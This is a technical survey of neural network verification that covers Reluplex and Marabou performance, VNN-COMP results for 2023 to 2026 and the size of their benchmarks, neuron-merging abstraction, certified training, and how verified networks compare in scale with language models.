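For input 5, Reluplex took about 2,400 times as long when the radius was ten times as large. A larger box lets more ReLUs change phase and loosens the bounds on every neuron. Input 1 behaves differently because its label changes at a radius between 0.025 and 0.05. The proof at 0.025, close to that boundary, took longer than for the other two inputs at the same radius. Once the box was large enough to contain a counterexample, Reluplex usually found one in less time than the proof at 0.025 took.

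These times are out of date. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, PyRAT from the French research organisation CEA, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries in the published list, which appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks. Some of that gain comes from better hardware, including a graphics processor, but hardware alone can't plausibly explain a drop from hours to seconds.

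### Marabou 2.0 against an early version

Wu and colleagues compared versions of Marabou on 745 queries from four of its applications: loops in robot behavior, haze on traffic signs, activation patterns in the ACAS Xu networks, and explanations of a digit classifier's decisions. Each version had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and one hour per query, and Marabou 2.0 ran without external solvers.

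Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the early version on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Its median peak memory was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version. Individual results varied widely. For one robot controller, Marabou 2.0 proved the absence of loops in 6 to 14 minutes on five queries that the early version could not finish in an hour. It found one loop in half a second, while the early version needed 29 minutes. But on another query, the early version found a loop in 0.1 seconds and Marabou 2.0 took 10.5 seconds. Solving times for satisfiable queries often depend partly on luck, because the search ends as soon as it finds a solution.

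The experiment measures improvement on the kinds of problems users had already applied Marabou to. It does not measure how Marabou compares with other tools, for which the competition is the best evidence.

### Marabou's record in the competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Research teams propose benchmarks, each a set of related queries with a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, or one with fewer processors and a graphics card. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get proportionally fewer.

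| Year | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1st, 721 solved | 2nd, 594 solved | 452 solved |
| 2024 | 1st, 2,285 solved | 3rd, 1,394 solved | 8th, 489 solved |
| 2025 | 1st, 2,575 solved | did not compete | 2nd, 2,437 solved |
| 2026 | 1st, 3,164 solved | did not compete | 4th, 2,637 solved |

The benchmarks change from year to year, so the counts are comparable only within a row. From 2024 on, the counts cover the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for.

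In 2023 Marabou had the best result of any tool that ran without a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it trailed tools such as α,β-CROWN, which propagates bounds on graphics processors, by a "non-trivial performance gap" that was widest on larger networks.

The 2024 result is harder to interpret. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, give Marabou 751.0 points, behind α,β-CROWN with the maximum of 1,200 and PyRAT with 1,000.8. They also count 403 of Marabou's answers as either incorrect or lacking a counterexample, without separating the two, so we can't tell how many were false. At least one fault was serious. Marabou passed the softmax and product constraints of vision transformers to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed for queries where counterexamples were expected. The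 α,β-CROWN team discovered this, and Marabou's developers were still investigating it when the results came out.

The version of Marabou's code listed for 2024 is the same one that competed in 2023. If that listing is correct and wasn't copied from the year before, Marabou fell from second to third because of better rivals and different benchmarks. NeuralSAT's last place in 2024 is also misleading, because it lost points for correct answers in the wrong format.

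Marabou is missing from the list of seven tools in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, although one further team withdrew during the evaluation. It is also missing from the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. Marabou did not run in those years, so the results don't show how it compares with the other tools. The competition awards no points for proofs, which much of the recent work on Marabou has been about, and the organisers describe mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal. However, Marabou cannot be assumed to have kept up, because the leading tools have improved since 2024 and NeuralSAT was well ahead of proof-producing Marabou on ACAS Xu in the PICID experiments.

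NeuralSAT is the better test of whether the SMT approach can still compete, because it combines clause learning with bound propagation on a graphics processor. In 2025 it scored 1,430.2 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,566.9. In 2026 it came fourth with 1,725.5, but this ranking depends heavily on penalties. The organisers counted 86 of its answers about the SafeNLP text classifiers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, and eight more on another benchmark, which wiped out its score on both. If those 94 answers had earned zero points instead of penalties, NeuralSAT would have had about 1,866 points and finished third, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. So a tool that uses SMT-style search can rank highly if it also computes bounds quickly, though the competition doesn't measure how much of NeuralSAT's success comes from clause learning.

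Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines mostly familiar techniques, including bound propagation with optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and a search on the graphics processor. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

### The largest networks in 2026

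The table lists some of the 2026 benchmarks, from the largest network to the smallest. The time limits are averages per query. The last column gives the number of queries that the most successful tool solved, except in the vision transformer rows, which I explain below the table.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
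| cGAN, image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| NN4Sys, database and video systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 2 min | 194 of 194 |
| MetaRoom, indoor robot vision | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100, colour photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
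| TinyImageNet, colour photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 min | 36 of 45 |
| CORA, small image classifiers | 0.6 and 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 |

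On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported UNSAT for all 200 queries, 77 more than the next-best tool, α,β-CROWN. No other tool refuted any of these answers, but the benchmark's creators had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so an unsound tool would probably go undetected, as they warn. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The table therefore gives α,β-CROWN's figure.

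The most striking result is for VGGNet16, a well-known classifier for ordinary photographs. The 18 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. However, 18 queries are a small sample, and changing one pixel leaves most of the network's ReLUs in a fixed phase.

α,β-CROWN left 209 queries in the regular track unsolved. Of these, 77 concern the vision transformers, 40 CIFAR-100, 28 the CORA networks, 23 TinyImageNet, and 22 a set of classifiers whose developers had trained them for verifiability. None of these networks is among the largest. On the traffic signs, no tool proved a single property. All 36 solved queries were counterexamples, and nine remain open. These networks use the sign function, so a tiny change in a neuron's input can flip its output completely.

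The percentages in the table do not fairly measure how difficulty grows with network size, because the benchmark designers chose the queries. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the percentages are lower than they would have been for a random sample of images.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competition entry, roughly show how many queries need a real search. SuperSimple tries a standard attack to find a counterexample, then computes bounds once, without case splits. It solved 1,551 queries in the regular track, most of them satisfiable. This was almost half as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved. SuperSimple proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, so its method failed on nearly three quarters of the properties that the winner proved.

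### Why the parameter count misleads

A verifier's running time is roughly the time per subquery multiplied by the number of subqueries. The number of parameters mainly affects the time per subquery. A network with ten times as many weights needs about ten times as many multiplications for one run, and somewhat more for back-substitution, but a graphics processor can offset much of this increase. The number of subqueries can double with every ReLU that the solver has to split on, and this growth soon exceeds what any hardware can offset.

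The number of undecided ReLUs is therefore a better guide than the number of parameters. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Suppose the input b of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU is always active and outputs b. The same value can be written as:

- 2 + ReLU(b − 2) − ReLU(2 − b)

For b = 1 this gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and for b = 3 it gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. Both new ReLUs change phase at b = 2, so one stable neuron has become two unstable ones. This is one way to destabilise a stable neuron, which the benchmark does systematically. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries, which included both original and rewritten networks. NeuralSAT solved 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52.

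The number of inputs matters because input splits work well only when there are few inputs. This is one reason the lattice networks, with two inputs, are manageable at 67 million parameters. The other is that most of their weights are zero, because several separate paths had to be packed into one fully connected network. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The CIFAR-100 networks are less than a tenth as large as the biggest generator but have 3,072 inputs.

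Large networks are also easier to verify when the input region is small enough. The MetaRoom queries test whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by less than a thousandth of a degree. Tools solved 99 of 100 queries, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. It is unclear whether anyone needs a guarantee for such small movements.

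The quadrotor benchmark, by contrast, has a network with only 275 parameters, but its queries cover whole rings of possible states instead of a tiny neighbourhood of one state. The network combines a controller, a simplified model of a small drone, and a function that should decrease as the drone approaches its target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, solved nine and PyRAT eight, all by finding counterexamples, and no other tool solved any. Some of the other tools may not have supported the benchmark, so their failures don't necessarily reflect a hard search. But PyRAT entered every benchmark, and it proved 15 properties of VGGNet16 and none of the quadrotor network.

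Distance from the decision boundary is harder to see in advance. Loose bounds are enough for a proof if the correct label leads by a wide margin everywhere in the region, but if the lead almost vanishes at some point, the solver has to keep splitting near that point until its bounds are nearly exact. It also has to keep splitting when the region is unsafe but counterexamples exist only in a tiny corner of it. This is why Reluplex's slowest answer for input 1 came just inside the safe radius. For the same reason, an engineer who searches for the exact radius will spend most of the time on the last few queries.

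Artificially constructed networks can also be easy to verify. One benchmark encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks, using the same kind of gadgets as the proof that verification is NP-hard. Four tools solved all 100 queries, half of which were satisfiable. However, the formulas have at most 100 variables, and modern SAT solvers easily handle random formulas of that size.

### Merging neurons

If a network is too large to verify, one option is to verify a smaller one in its place. The 2019 framework by Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network cannot reach the unwanted output, neither can the original.

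Suppose two earlier neurons have values h1 and h2 between 0 and 1, and the next layers compute:

- g1 = ReLU(2·h1 + h2)
- g2 = ReLU(h1 + 3·h2)
- y = g1 + g2

Both g1 and g2 push y upwards, so we can merge them into one neuron that takes the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of the outgoing weights:

- g = ReLU(2·h1 + 3·h2)
- y′ = 2·g

Since h1 and h2 are never negative, y = 3·h1 + 4·h2 and y′ = 4·h1 + 6·h2. The original output is at most 7 and the merged output at most 10. If the output property is y ≥ 12, the query is UNSAT on the merged network, so it is also UNSAT on the original, and the solver has to handle only one ReLU instead of two. If the property is y ≥ 8, the merged network has a solution at h1 = h2 = 1, but this counterexample is spurious because the original network outputs only 7 there. The framework then splits the merged neuron again and repeats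 the query. Marabou uses the same loop of abstraction and refinement for sigmoids, while this framework applies it to the structure of the network.

Merging requires all the neurons in a group to affect the output in the same direction. In most networks a neuron raises the output along some paths and lowers it along others, so the framework first replaces it with up to four copies, each with a consistent effect. The copies enlarge the network before merging shrinks it. The later method with interval biases avoids this initial growth.

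Merging neurons helps most when the property holds by a wide margin, because a crude approximation of the network is then enough to prove it. When the margin is small, the solver has to undo most of the merging after already spending time on the smaller networks. Merging is therefore least useful near the decision boundary, where the original query is hardest.

A related approach is to shrink the network permanently and deploy the smaller version. Wu and colleagues cite work that uses Marabou in a pruning algorithm that removes neurons while provably keeping the output within a chosen error margin. The user then no longer has to link two networks during verification, but someone must first run the verifier on the large network to justify the pruning.

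### Training for verifiability

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. One common method uses interval propagation at each training step to compute bounds for a small box around a training image, then penalises the worst scores those bounds allow. Gradient descent then favours weights that keep even crude intervals tight. This is why the networks with certified training in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments tended to have so few unstable ReLUs.

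The price is accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen contributed a benchmark to the 2026 competition that uses six convolutional networks, each trained with a mixture of this kind of penalty and ordinary adversarial training. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Images and radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timeouts |
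|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of its images correctly. Training for a radius of 8/255 lowers accuracy to 57%, and the proofs cover little more than a third of the images.

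On CIFAR-10, the larger radius produced fewer timeouts, the opposite of the pattern in Reluplex's results. This is probably because each network was trained for its own radius, and training for a larger radius forces the weights to keep the bounds tight. Radius predicts difficulty well for a fixed network, but much less well across networks trained differently.

The second row of the table also shows how timeouts can distort a comparison between networks. The wide network is robust on at least 60.28% of images, and the figure could be as high as 74.61% if every image that timed out is robust. The normal network's figure is between 66.04% and 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is more robust unless the timed-out queries are resolved.

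Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, after using almost 35 days of computing time. Kaulen argues that verification has become a bottleneck for this kind of training, since a more robust network has limited practical value if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time. His benchmark deliberately oversamples hard cases. Of its 60 queries, α,β-CROWN solved 38, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

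### Compared with language models

Even the largest verified network is small next to a modern language model. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16. Moonshot AI reported about one trillion for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The leading American companies no longer publish parameter counts for their best models.

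Language models differ from VGGNet16 in architecture as well as size. The factor of 7,000 in size might be manageable on its own, given that the largest networks in these experiments grew from 13,000 parameters to 138 million in nine years. But VGGNet16 consists of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, and language models are transformers. The competition's vision transformers have at most three layers and 76,000 parameters. They are deliberately shallow and narrow, and use batch normalisation, which is linear after training, instead of layer normalisation. α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 77 of the 200 queries, each about a change of one colour step per pixel. Some of the larger image generators also contain a transformer, but they have only five inputs.

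Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers on verifying large GPT models, but the competition has no benchmark of that kind. Its closest benchmark is SafeNLP, whose classifiers decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,080 queries, taking at most 20 seconds per query. The proofs cover only the small classifier, on boxes of numbers around known sentences. The queries don't include the language model, so a rephrased sentence has no guarantee if the model maps it outside those boxes.
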